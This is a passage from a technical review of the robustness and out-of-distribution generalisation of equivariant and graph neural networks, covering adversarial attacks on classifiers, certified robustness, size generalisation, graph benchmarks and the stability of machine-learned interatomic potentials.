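*Can We Have It All?* also proves a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness in a simple statistical model. Its supplement states the conditions, which include a large number of inputs d and data built from a cyclic code, a set of sequences in which circularly shifting any member gives a member of the set. The attacker may change each input by up to 4/√d, which is 0.14 for 784 pixels. The proof does not cover trained deep networks, so the evidence for those comes from the experiments. A training schedule that gradually increased the difficulty of both kinds of change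 improved both kinds of robustness, so at least part of the trade-off depends on how the network is trained. The results compare training methods, so they do not show that replacing ordinary layers with equivariant ones makes a network less robust.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) describe a different problem that they also call invariance. A network trained to ignore pixel changes may also ignore changes that turn one digit into another. Gosch and colleagues call the same failure in graphs over-robustness.

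One of the networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested was certified against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The certificate guaranteed correct predictions on 87 per cent of test digits, assuming that the changes did not alter their true labels. The researchers altered digits within this limit and asked 40 people to label a mixture of altered and original ones. On 100 digits altered by a program, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time.

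This result applies directly to trained deep networks, but only if the budget is large enough to change the true class. A better measure of distance is hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of other classes is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Real symmetries reduced the problem slightly. Robust networks agreed with people more often when training also included small rotations and shifts, but still less often than an undefended network.

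### Experiments in which equivariant layers helped

The most direct recent evidence in favour of equivariance comes from *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025), which tested networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, using two standard attacks. FGSM calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. PGD takes repeated steps within the budget.

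Some of the networks differed from an ordinary one only in the first layer, which had an ordinary branch alongside branches for quarter turns and changes of scale. On CIFAR-100, a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.01 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 2.5 per cent and that of the network with all three branches to 29.6 per cent. The branched networks are not equivariant as a whole, because their other layers are ordinary.

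Wang and colleagues also built a ten-layer network in which every convolution is equivariant under quarter turns. They compared this network, which had no adversarial training, with an ordinary network that did. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Attack | Budget per pixel | Equivariant network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.03 | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
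| PGD | 0.03 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 37.8 | 42.1 |

The equivariant network was slightly more accurate than the other network under FGSM, a one-step attack, but less accurate under PGD, which is stronger. At a budget of 0.05, switching from FGSM to PGD lowered its accuracy by 22 points, compared with 15 for the other network, so a still stronger attack might reduce it further. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of PGD steps and report no adaptive attack, so the accuracies under attack are best treated as upper limits.

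The gains also varied between designs. A network that applied ordinary and equivariant layers in sequence kept almost no accuracy under PGD at larger budgets. On attacked images that already had noise, blur or other damage, the network with branches for both rotation and scale averaged 3.0 per cent at a budget of 0.01. The ordinary network averaged 7.3 per cent, and one with only the rotation branch 13.6. (When nobody attacks the images, keeping track of transformations can help with such damage, as *Steerable Equivariant Representation Learning* (2023) found in 40 of 45 comparisons with an invariant network.)

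The theory in Wang and colleagues' paper does not explain the gains. They prove that a network's sensitivity is the same at every point of an orbit. If the network withstands all changes to a photograph up to a length of 0.02, it also withstands them for the photograph's quarter turns, but the proof does not show that this length is larger than in an ordinary network. They also argue that the gradient varies little along the orbit, but this gives no information about small changes when the group contains only quarter turns. They note in the proof that equivariance does not constrain how the gradient varies away from the orbit.

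### Measuring distance after the best alignment

All these tests measure an attack by how much it changes the raw numbers in the input, which can be misleading when the task has a symmetry. For example, renumbering the nodes of a three-node path can change its edges from 1–2 and 2–3 to 1–2 and 1–3. This counts as one deletion and one addition, even though the graph is the same.

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, therefore measure the distance between two inputs after aligning them as well as possible:

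d̂(x, x′) = min_g d(x, g·x′).

Here d is the ordinary distance, and g runs over the task's symmetry group. For graphs, d̂ is the smallest number of edge changes that makes one graph a renumbered copy of the other. It is 0 for the two versions of the path. For molecules, d̂ is the distance that remains after the best rotation, shift and matching of atoms. If two identical atoms are 2 units apart and an attacker rotates the pair and stretches the gap to 2.1, the best alignment leaves each atom 0.05 units out of place. Then d̂ is √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07, however far the pair has rotated.

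Rotating the input may also rotate the correct output. Suppose a network predicts a force of (1, 0) on an atom, and someone then rotates the molecule a quarter turn anticlockwise and adds a little noise. If the noise hardly affects the true force, the prediction should now be close to (0, 1). An ordinary robustness test would penalise that prediction and reward a network that still predicted (1, 0). Schuchardt and colleagues instead undo the rotation before comparing the outputs. A prediction of (0.1, 1) becomes (1, −0.1), which differs from the original by 0.1.

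In their definition, a prediction is robust if

d_out(f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x′)) ≤ δ

for every g in the group and every x′ within a distance ε of x. The budget ε limits only the part of the change that is not a symmetry, and δ is the largest acceptable change in the output. The comparison has to undo the same g that acted on the input. Using the best alignment of the outputs instead would excuse a network that rotated the force in the wrong direction.

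If the network is equivariant, f(g·x′) = g·f(x′). The g and g⁻¹ then cancel, leaving

d_out(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ,

which is the ordinary definition of robustness. An existing certificate for an equivariant network therefore covers more inputs than it seems to. A certificate against two edge edits also covers every renumbering of every graph within two edits. Nobody has to calculate the aligned distance, which for graphs is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. The certificate still covers only two real edits, however, so the new definition does not make the network more resistant to them.

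Aligning by rotation makes sense only if the task has that symmetry, as it does for cell nuclei but not for handwritten digits.

Schuchardt and colleagues also let different edits count differently toward the budget. If an added edge counts as 2 and a deleted edge as 1, a budget of 4 allows two additions or four deletions. On the citation graph Cora-ML, giving additions more weight greatly increased the share of predictions they could certify at a given budget, while giving deletions more weight had almost no effect. This agrees with Bojchevski and colleagues' finding that added edges are the hardest to certify against.

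### Attacks and certificates for point clouds and molecules

A *point cloud* represents an object by a list of points on its surface. An attacker can move these points slightly so that a network misclassifies the object. Because the order of the list is arbitrary, some attacks limit the size of the change using distances that ignore order. One is the *Hausdorff distance*, the largest distance from any point in either cloud to the nearest point in the other. Another is the *Chamfer distance*, which averages these nearest-point distances or their squares.

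The choice of distance determines which attacks the budget allows. Moving one point out of 1,000 away from the surface by 0.5 gives a Hausdorff distance of 0.5, but adds only 0.0005 to the average distance from the altered cloud to the original. Moving every point by 0.01 keeps the Hausdorff distance at or below 0.01 but can raise the average to 0.01. A limit on the average therefore permits a few conspicuous outliers, while a limit on the Hausdorff distance permits small changes everywhere. Neither distance depends on the order of the points, so results from these attacks remain valid under Schuchardt and colleagues' definition when reordering is the only symmetry.

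Schuchardt and colleagues certified networks for point clouds using randomised smoothing, which combines a network's predictions for noisy copies of the input. Both the noise and the method of combining predictions have to preserve the symmetry. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction does so for reordering, rotations, reflections and shifts. The team used this noise and a majority vote to test PointNet and DGCNN on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects in 40 classes. Both networks were more than 80 per cent accurate, but DGCNN had clearly higher certified accuracy as the allowed movement of the points grew. These certificates cover small movements of the points and any reordering of them, but not rotations of the object, because the test treated only reordering as a symmetry.

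Schuchardt and colleagues certified the forces predicted by DimeNet++ on MD17, a collection of configurations of eight molecules. They combined the noisy predictions by taking the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of them, because a majority vote does not work for forces. Rotating all the predictions rotates this centre with them.

The budgets went up to 2 femtometres (0.00002 ångströms), only about a fifty-thousandth of the length of a carbon–hydrogen bond. Within them, the average guaranteed limits on the change in forces were 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's average test errors, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. Schuchardt and colleagues present the result mainly as protection against measurement errors and errors from earlier steps of a simulation. Stronger noise extends the certificates to larger displacements, but the guaranteed limit on the change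 in forces grows roughly in proportion.

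## Testing on graphs that differ from the training graphs

Certificates cover small changes to a known input. People also use graph networks on graphs that are not altered copies of anything in the training data, such as larger molecules or next year's payments. No adversary chooses these structural shifts, but they can be far larger than any change a certificate covers. Bahi found them in nearly every application of graph networks, as changes in graph size, structure, node features or label balance.

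### Setting up the test

A random split hides the problem because it puts the same kinds of graph in the training and test sets. A more informative test has five steps:

1. Name the property that will change in use, such as size, number of neighbours, homophily, time or domain.
2. Split the data by that property. For a fraud detector, train on payments up to June and test on those from July.
3. Train the same network on a random split of the same proportions.
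4. Run a model that ignores the edges on both splits.
5. Choose the settings on separate validation data, never on the test data.

Suppose a graph network scores 85 per cent on the random split and 70 on the shifted one, while the model without edges scores 75 and 74. The node features are still nearly as useful as before, so the graph network's drop comes from how it uses the edges. Without the fourth step, the designer could not tell whether the drop came from the use of edges or from a change in the features.

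The shifted test data may also be harder in themselves. To check, the designer can train a second network on other shifted data and evaluate it on the same test examples. If it scores no better than the first network, the shift is not the cause of the low score.

The choice of validation data matters too. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) describes a set-up with two validation sets, one that resembles the training data and one that is shifted. Settings chosen on the shifted set may do better, but designers can get that benefit in practice only if they can collect shifted data in advance.

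A *covariate shift* changes the inputs but not the rule that connects them to the labels, while a *concept shift* changes the rule. A network trained on a homophilous graph faces a concept shift on a heterophilous one, because the same neighbours now indicate a different label. The network can't learn the new rule from the training graphs alone, so it needs some information about the new graphs.

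### Why size matters

If a network trains on graphs where every node has the value 1 and at most 4 neighbours, the sum over a node's neighbours never exceeds 4. A test node with 40 neighbours gives a sum of 40, far outside that range. The mean is still 1, but it contains no information about the number of neighbours.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how networks whose nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero behave outside the training range. They proved that the output of a very wide two-layer network approaches a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. Suppose a network has learned x² for inputs from 0 to 4 and continues along the slope at 4, which is 8. For an input of 40, it would predict 16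 + 8 × 36 = 304 instead of 1,600.

A graph network can therefore extrapolate if the parts with trained weights only have to learn linear functions, and the architecture supplies the rest. Finding shortest paths is an example. The standard algorithm repeats the update

d(u) = min_v [d(v) + w(v, u)],

where d(v) is the best distance found so far for neighbour v and w(v, u) is the length of the edge. If two neighbours have distances 3 and 5 and their edges have lengths 4 and 1, the new distance is min(7, 6) = 6. A network that aggregates by taking the minimum only has to learn the addition, which is linear. One that aggregates by summing has to imitate the minimum with its trained weights, and the imitation fails outside the training range.

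Xu and colleagues found that networks with a built-in minimum operation predicted shortest paths well on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and edge lengths, while networks that used sums did not. The choice of operation mattered much less on graphs like the training ones, so a test on a random split of the data would barely have revealed the difference. The drawback is that the designer has to know roughly which algorithm solves the task.

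The training graphs also have to be varied. Xu and colleagues studied the task of finding the largest number of neighbours that any node in a graph has. They proved that a network with a maximum in its readout learns the right rule if the training graphs differ enough in their largest and smallest numbers of neighbours. Rings don't differ in this way, because every node in a ring has two neighbours. Rings also have as many edges as nodes, so a network trained on them to count edges might count nodes instead and fail on graphs where the two numbers differ.

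### Local patterns missing from the training graphs

Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, traced failures on larger graphs to neighbourhoods unlike those seen in training. A node's *d-pattern* is its colour after d rounds of the Weisfeiler–Leman test, so a network with d layers gives the same output for all nodes with the same d-pattern. If nodes have no features, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbours, and its 2-pattern also includes how many neighbours each of those has.

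Yehudai and colleagues proved that, with a few extra layers, a network can assign any output to each pattern independently. So if every test graph contains a pattern missing from the training graphs, some choice of weights is perfect in training and arbitrarily wrong in testing. For example, a network can count edges by adding up the number of neighbours of each node and halving the total. A second network does the same but counts 0 for any node with more than four neighbours. Both are perfect on graphs that have no such nodes. On a star with five outer nodes, the first gives the correct answer, (5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 5, and the second gives (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

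Yehudai and colleagues used random graphs to test whether training picks the bad weights, which the proof leaves open. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each pair was joined with probability 0.3. The labels came from another graph network with fixed random weights, so a solution that worked for every size existed. When the test graphs grew and the probability stayed at 0.3, each node had more neighbours and the error rose. When they lowered the probability to keep the number of neighbours constant, the networks did much better. On graphs of 100 nodes, the error was lowest at a probability of 0.15, which gives each node about 15 neighbours, close to the 12 to 15 in training. The number of neighbours thus mattered more than the number of nodes. The error on validation graphs of the training sizes was practically zero throughout, so it did not reveal the errors on larger graphs.

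They also trained networks on the smaller half of the graphs in each of seven real datasets and tested them on the largest tenth. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. The pattern distance runs from 0, when small and large graphs have the same mix of patterns, to 1, when they have none in common. The last column is for networks that first learned to predict a summary of each node's pattern, using unlabelled large graphs as well as small ones.

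| Dataset | Pattern distance | Small graphs | Large graphs | Large graphs, pattern training first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer (social) | 1.00 | 56.5 | 41.1 | 44.0 |
| Twitch (social) | 1.00 | 69.7 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| IMDB-B (social) | 0.99 | 63.2 | 55.9 | 61.9 |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 84.7 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.16 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| NCI109 (molecules) | 0.16 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 74.8 |
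| D&D (proteins) | 0.15 | 71.1 | 76.3 | 74.9 |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points on five of the datasets. The pattern distance predicted the size of the fall poorly, since accuracy fell by nearly 10 points on the two molecular datasets, where the distance was 0.16, but did not fall on Proteins, where it was 0.48. On Deezer, a two-class task, the network did worse than chance, so the rule it had learned was misleading for large graphs.

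A network can fail even when every pattern in the test graphs also appeared in training. *Tackling Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data* (2023) points out that without node features, rings of all sizes have identical patterns, just as the two triangles and the ring of six did. A network can therefore fail at a task that depends on the length of a ring.

### Stability when the graph changes slightly

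For some networks, theory gives a limit on how much a small change to the graph can alter the output. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro, 2019) studies networks built from the spectral filters described earlier, which multiply a signal's component at eigenvalue λ by h(λ). When the graph changes, h stays the same but the eigenvalues move, so the filter multiplies by different values.

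The Laplacian of the three-node path has the eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. If every edge becomes 10 per cent stronger, they become 0, 1.1 and 3.3. The filter h(λ) = 1 − λ/3 then multiplies the components by 1, 0.63 and −0.1 instead of 1, 0.67 and 0. The largest eigenvalue moves furthest, so a filter that is steep there is the most sensitive. Gama and colleagues therefore require

|λ · h′(λ)| ≤ C,

where h′ is the slope of h. Strengthening all edges by 10 per cent moves each eigenvalue by 0.1λ, so this condition limits the change in every factor to about 0.1C.

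The drawback is that the filter has to become flat at high frequencies. At λ = 100 its slope is at most C/100, so with C = 1 it multiplies the components at 100 and 101 by factors that differ by at most about 0.01, which barely separates them. *Discriminability of Single-Layer Graph Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a smaller C makes the network more stable but also makes the filter flatten at a lower frequency.

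The nonlinearity recovers some of what the filter misses. On the path, the signal (1, −2, 1) lies entirely at eigenvalue 3 and (1, 0, −1) entirely at eigenvalue 1. Replacing negative numbers with zero gives (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Their means are no longer zero but 0.67 and 0.33, so part of each signal is now at eigenvalue 0, where a stable filter in the next layer can tell them apart. Gama and colleagues conclude that a graph network, unlike a linear filter, can be both stable and sensitive to high frequencies.

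The theory compares two graphs with the same nodes, so it does not apply when the graph grows. It is meant for errors in measuring a graph and for gradual change, not for worst-case edits. The bound is useful only if C is small, which ordinary training does not ensure.

### Transfer between large graphs of the same kind

Results on *transferability* apply to graphs of different sizes that are assumed to approximate the same *graphon*, a function W(x, y) on pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 that gives the strength or probability of a connection. Each node corresponds to a number in this range. For a graph with two equal communities, W might be 0.6 within a community and 0.1 between them. With 100 nodes, each node has about 50 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.1 = 35 neighbours, and with 1,000 nodes about 350. Dividing by the number of nodes gives about 0.35 for both graphs. A neural network that scales its sums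 this way receives similar inputs from both graphs and so produces similar outputs.

*Graphon Neural Networks and the Transferability of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) proves a result of this type for graphs that a fixed rule constructs from a graphon. It excludes sparser graphs and graphs whose edges are drawn at random. *Transferability of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) allows any continuous filter and any graphs that approximate the same graphon, and it bounds the error for finite graphs. *Graph neural networks and non-commuting operators* (2024) extends the theory to graphs with several sets of edges on the same nodes, and proves that the error shrinks to zero as the graphs grow. For finite graphs, *Transferability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) finds that a filter that separates frequencies more sharply transfers less well, which is the same kind of trade-off as for stability.

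A graphon describes *dense* graphs, in which each node's number of neighbours grows in proportion to the total number of nodes. Many real graphs break this main assumption. In a social network where people have about ten friends each, a person is connected to 1 per cent of the others if there are 1,000 people, but to only 0.001 per cent if there are a million. As such networks grow, they all converge to a graphon that is zero everywhere, whatever their structure, so their shared limit gives no reason to expect a model's outputs on two of them to be similar. Citation networks are also sparse, as are molecules, since an atom forms only a few bonds however large the molecule is.

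Comparing local patterns is more useful for sparse graphs. If large and small graphs contain the same proportions of each kind of neighbourhood, a message-passing network computes node states in the same proportions for both. The average of those states is therefore the same, although their sum grows with the number of nodes.

### Bounds based on the distance between graphs

A third kind of guarantee starts from how far a test graph lies from the training graphs. Suppose that when two graphs are a distance d apart, the network's outputs differ by at most L·d and the correct answers by at most K·d. Then

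error on the test graph ≤ error on the nearest training graph + (L + K)·d.

With a training error of 0.1, L = 1.5, K = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the error is at most 0.1 + (1.5 + 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.7. The bound follows from the two assumptions, but both are hard to establish. K depends on the unknown rule behind the labels, and L can be very large, as in Yehudai and colleagues' network that is perfect on the training graphs and arbitrarily wrong on others. The distance also has to reflect what matters for the task, since removing one edge can disconnect a graph.

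Abbahaddou derived a related bound for data augmentation, in which the gap between training and test error depends on the distance between the network's representations of the original and augmented graphs. Augmented graphs that the network represents very differently from the originals may therefore do more harm than good.

### What benchmarks of shifted graphs have found

Early benchmarks established splitting data by a named property. The WILDS collection (2021) included molecules split by *scaffold*, the core of rings and links that remains when the side groups are removed. All molecules with the same scaffold go into the same part of the split. According to *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025), the Graph Out-of-Distribution benchmark (GOOD, 2022) has 11 datasets and 51 splits, and was the first to include covariate and concept shifts within the same domain.

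*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 12 methods. Five of them are *graph foundation models*, which train on many graphs and then adapt to new ones. The table shows six of the methods on two molecular tasks. The BACE task is to predict whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme, and Tox21 concerns toxicity. The score is the chance, in per cent, that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50. BGRL first learns from unlabelled graphs, and the last three rows are foundation models.

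| Method | BACE, random split | BACE, new scaffolds | Tox21, random split | Tox21, new scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 64.5 | 52.1 | 78.5 | 72.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 66.7 | 56.9 | 80.9 | 74.9 |
| BGRL | 85.3 | 61.7 | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| UniGraph2 | 68.5 | 56.7 | 75.5 | 70.2 |
| GIT | 82.8 | 65.2 | 83.0 | 76.0 |
| OFA | 84.0 | 66.6 | 81.8 | 75.5 |

Every method did worse on new scaffolds. A small drop is a poor reason to choose a model, because the model can still score lower than others. Guo and colleagues single out GraphSAGE on BACE and UniGraph2 on Tox21 for the smallest drops. On BACE, GraphSAGE lost 9.7 points and OFA lost 17.3, but OFA still scored almost 10 points higher on the new scaffolds. On Tox21, UniGraph2 had the smallest drop but also the lowest score on both splits. A test should report both scores as well as the difference.

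The methods ranked differently under other shifts. When the models trained on papers from 2010 or earlier and classified papers from 2017 or later, even OFA, which had the smallest drop, lost 9.6 points. When the training nodes had many neighbours and the test nodes had few, GraphMAE, another method that starts with unlabelled graphs, had the smallest average drop, at 6.8 points. Part of that drop may not come from the shift. Nodes with few neighbours have less evidence around them, and most methods in the study were also less accurate on them under an ordinary split.

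Random damage did much less harm than these shifts. After Guo and colleagues deleted half of the edges at random, a graph attention network lost only 1.5 points on average across four graphs. They did not test a model that ignores the edges, so it is unclear how much the edges contributed in the first place.

### Whether special methods beat ordinary training

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training examples. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* lists six alternatives from the GOOD benchmark, most of which need the training data in groups, such as molecules of different sizes:

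- **GroupDRO** concentrates on the group with the highest error.
- **VREx** penalises differences in error between groups.
- **IRM** looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every group.
- **DANN and Coral** make the network's internal states look alike across groups.
- **Mixup** trains on blends of examples.

Suppose 900 small graphs have an average error of 0.2 and 100 large ones an average of 0.8. Ordinary training minimizes the overall average, 0.26, which gives the large graphs only a tenth of the weight, whereas GroupDRO would focus on reducing the 0.8. This helps if the test graphs resemble the large training graphs. If they are much larger still, low error on both training groups does not guarantee low error on the test graphs.

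Yehudai and colleagues compared a different set of methods directly. Their pattern training raised average accuracy on large graphs from 63.5 to 67.5 per cent. Four other ways of learning from unlabelled graphs, each in two versions, averaged between 57.1 and 60.5 per cent, worse than ordinary training. Pattern training was designed for the kind of shift being tested and had access to unlabelled graphs of the test sizes. Its results also varied a lot between runs, by about 12 points on NCI1. Labelling a few large graphs may be a simpler remedy, since ordinary training with ten of them did about as well as pattern training.

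The evidence therefore does not support using a special method by default. A designer should tune ordinary training as carefully as the special method, and adopt the special method only if it performs better under the kind of shift expected in use.

### Foundation models on unfamiliar domains

A foundation model might cope with shifts because it has already seen many kinds of graph. But unlike the texts used to train a language model, which share words, a citation network and a molecule have no features in common. Guo and colleagues gave all graphs a common format by describing every node in text and converting the text to 768 numbers. With this format, no foundation model was best overall. On BACE's new scaffolds, OFA and GIT clearly beat GraphSAGE, but the other three foundation models did slightly worse than GraphSAGE. Ten methods were also tested on predicting missing links in two knowledge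 graphs, where the entities to be ranked were absent from training. OFA was the best of the ten on one graph and the worst on the other.

In *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* (2025), Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues argued that no true foundation model for graphs existed yet, and that the specialised ones often barely improved on ordinary graph networks. They also ran a small experiment, training a single network on molecules, images turned into graphs, and the function calls of computer programs, with separate input and output layers for each dataset. Compared with training on one dataset at a time, a graph transformer's accuracy on the function calls rose from 81.9 to 88.9 per cent, but its error on molecules rose from 0.101 to 0.144 and its score on images fell from 0.29 to 0.11. Each figure comes from a single run.

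They then froze the shared part and trained new input and output layers on other datasets. Reusing the shared part helped most when this training was short, even on social networks, which were missing from the earlier training. On peptides, the message-passing version sometimes did worse than a network trained from scratch. Transfer between domains is possible but not reliable. A fair test also has to keep every graph from the new domain out of the earlier training data, which becomes harder to check as training collections grow.

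### Whether the benchmarks need graphs at all

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues mainly criticised the benchmarks. In one test, they replaced each molecule's bonds with a fixed, evenly connected graph that carried no chemical information. The networks did as well or better with the replacement edges in five of nine comparisons. If a network stays accurate on such a dataset when the edges change, it may not depend on them, like the defence that deleted every edge of the Chameleon graph.

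*Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (2024) found that on citation and co-author networks, a carefully tuned neural network that used only node features performed almost as well as most graph neural networks, although a substantial gap remained on Cora and Citeseer.

Weak baselines can also exaggerate progress. Papers testing new graph transformers on PCQM4Mv2, a large molecular dataset, had long compared them with a message-passing network from 2021 that had an error of 0.1195. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues retrained the same type of network with new settings and got an error of 0.0913, close to the transformers' 0.083 to 0.091. Their network was also about six times as large, so tuning alone may not explain the improvement.

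*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* measured how common this is, using a language model to collect results from 885 papers. In 67.1 per cent of them, at least one method scored significantly worse than an earlier paper had reported for it. Old datasets with known faults also remain popular. In 57.3 per cent of the papers that use Cornell, a small heterophilous graph, every graph method scores below the best known result from a method that ignores the edges. Some of these comparisons may be unfair, because the leaderboard can mix results from different test procedures. It also leaves out tests on shifted data, so it cannot show whether a leading method stays ahead when the graphs change.

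*GraphBench* (2025), which shares several authors with the position paper, responds with new datasets from areas such as chip design, logic and weather. For each dataset, it fixes the task, the measure of success and a split that reflects how the data would change in practice. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues exempt geometric deep learning on three-dimensional structures from their criticism. They credit its success to real applications and meaningful benchmarks, and note that the graph is often secondary because the positions of the atoms carry most of the information.

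## Testing models used for molecules, proteins and weather

Benchmarks for molecules usually score single predictions, but many applications chain predictions. A molecular simulation may chain hundreds of thousands of them, and a weather model starts each forecast from the previous one. In both cases, a low error on separate test examples does not guarantee a usable result.

### How small force errors build up

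A test that reports only the average size of a model's errors gives the same score whether those errors cancel or add up over a simulation. For example, simulating 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) in steps of one femtosecond takes 500,000 steps. Suppose the error in each step changes the total energy by one millionth of a unit. If the errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the final total is typically off by about √500,000 ≈ 707 millionths, or 0.0007 units. If they are all positive, it is off by 0.5 units.

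The simulation can also reach arrangements of atoms that the training data did not cover. The errors are larger there and push the atoms further from the arrangements in the training data.

*Forces are not Enough* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested nine potentials of that time by running simulations with them. The table shows results for 64 water molecules. A run counted as stable until the distances between its atoms strayed too far from those in the reference simulation. Diffusion is the rate at which molecules spread out. Its reference value is 2.3, and it could be measured only in long stable runs.

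| Potential | Force error (meV/Å) | Stable for (of 500 ps) | Error in diffusion (10⁻⁹ m²/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | – |
| GemNet-dT | 1.3 | 7 | – |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | – |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.18 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.04 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 2.23 |

GemNet-T had the lowest force error, but its simulation failed a twentieth of the way through. Its energy is exactly invariant under rotation, but this built-in symmetry did not prevent the failure. Neither smaller time steps nor nine times as much training data fixed it. SphereNet's simulations ran to the end but were still inaccurate, because the error in diffusion was almost as large as the value itself.

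Even NequIP, the best model overall, had trouble with rare states. It finished five of six runs on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule with several preferred shapes. The run it didn't finish started from a shape that was scarce in the training data.

### Forces that heat the atoms

The main difference between GemNet-T and GemNet-dT is that GemNet-T derives forces from an energy, while GemNet-dT predicts them directly. GemNet-T finished all six runs on alanine dipeptide, and GemNet-dT finished none. But both were stable on a solid battery material, where GemNet-dT was 2.6 times as fast.

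Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, examined what direct prediction does to a simulation. They measured how far forces are from being the derivative of any energy, using the matrix J, which records how much each force component changes when each coordinate changes. If the forces come from an energy, J is symmetric. The measure is

λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖,

which is 0 for forces that come from an energy and 1 for forces with no such part. The force (−x, −y) pulls a particle towards the centre and has λ = 0. Adding a slight swirl, 0.1 · (−y, x), gives J the rows (−1, −0.1) and (0.1, −1), and λ rises to about 0.1.

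For water, the best direct model that Bigi and colleagues trained had a λ of only 0.004. But in a simulation that should have kept total energy constant, it heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). If that rate held steady, water at 300 kelvin would reach 600 kelvin in about 43 picoseconds. ORB-v2, a general-purpose model that also predicts forces directly, heated the water about ten times as fast, but it had not been trained on this water data.

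A *thermostat*, which adjusts the atoms' speeds during the simulation, can hide the problem. With a strong thermostat acting on each atom separately, the average temperature was correct to within about 0.1 degrees, but the molecules diffused about five times too slowly. A thermostat acting on all the atoms together disturbed their motion less, but left hydrogen 4 degrees too cold and oxygen 10 degrees too hot. With ORB-v2, hydrogen was 36 degrees too hot and oxygen 70 degrees too cold, though the overall average was within a degree of the target.

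Bigi and colleagues' own models had no built-in rotational symmetry, but the version that derived its forces from an energy still kept a steady temperature. In these tests, deriving forces from an energy mattered more than exact rotational symmetry. Augmentation can approximate rotational symmetry well, but it cannot teach energy conservation in the same way, because energy conservation doesn't correspond to any transformation of the input.

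The fix is to have one model predict both kinds of force. The simulation uses the direct forces at most steps and corrects them with the energy-based forces at every eighth. If an energy-based step takes twice as long as a direct one, the average step takes 1 + (2 − 1)/8 = 1.125 times as long as a direct one. In practice the slowdown was about 20 per cent, and the results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-based simulation.

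### Potentials that are too soft

A *universal potential* covers most of the periodic table, so users can simulate a new material without training a model for it. Its training data come from *density functional theory* (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that is accurate enough for many purposes but slow. Much of the early data came from calculations that let a crystal settle into its lowest-energy arrangement, so most of the examples lie close to that arrangement, where forces are small.

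Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* that three such potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, underestimated energies and forces when atoms were away from their equilibrium arrangements. They fitted a line to predicted forces plotted against DFT forces. A slope of 0.86 would mean that a model typically predicts 0.86 for a true force of 1. The slope was below 1 for more than 90 per cent of 1,000 compounds, as if the springs joining the atoms were too soft.

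Softening matters most for rare events. For a magnesium ion moving through a crystal, the energy barriers predicted by the three potentials were off by 0.30 to 0.49 electronvolts on average, and were usually too low. Because the rate of jumps depends exponentially on the barrier, lowering it by 0.30 electronvolts at room temperature makes jumps about 100,000 times as frequent, so a poor conductor could look like an excellent one.

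Because much of the error has the same sign, a simple correction removes part of it. Multiplying the predicted energy by a constant multiplies every force by the same constant. Deng and colleagues fitted this constant for CHGNet using a single high-energy arrangement of one compound, Li₂B₃PO₈. The slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965, close to the correct value of 1, but the average force error fell only from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. A constant fitted to one compound also may not suit another. Fine-tuning all the weights on ten arrangements lowered the error to 0.125 eV/Å.

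The other remedy is more varied training data. In *PET-MAD as a lightweight universal interatomic potential for advanced materials modeling*, Mazitov, Bigi and colleagues (2025) altered stable structures to widen the range of atomic arrangements. They report that their small model is competitive with leading ones despite its small training set.

### Current potentials under pressure

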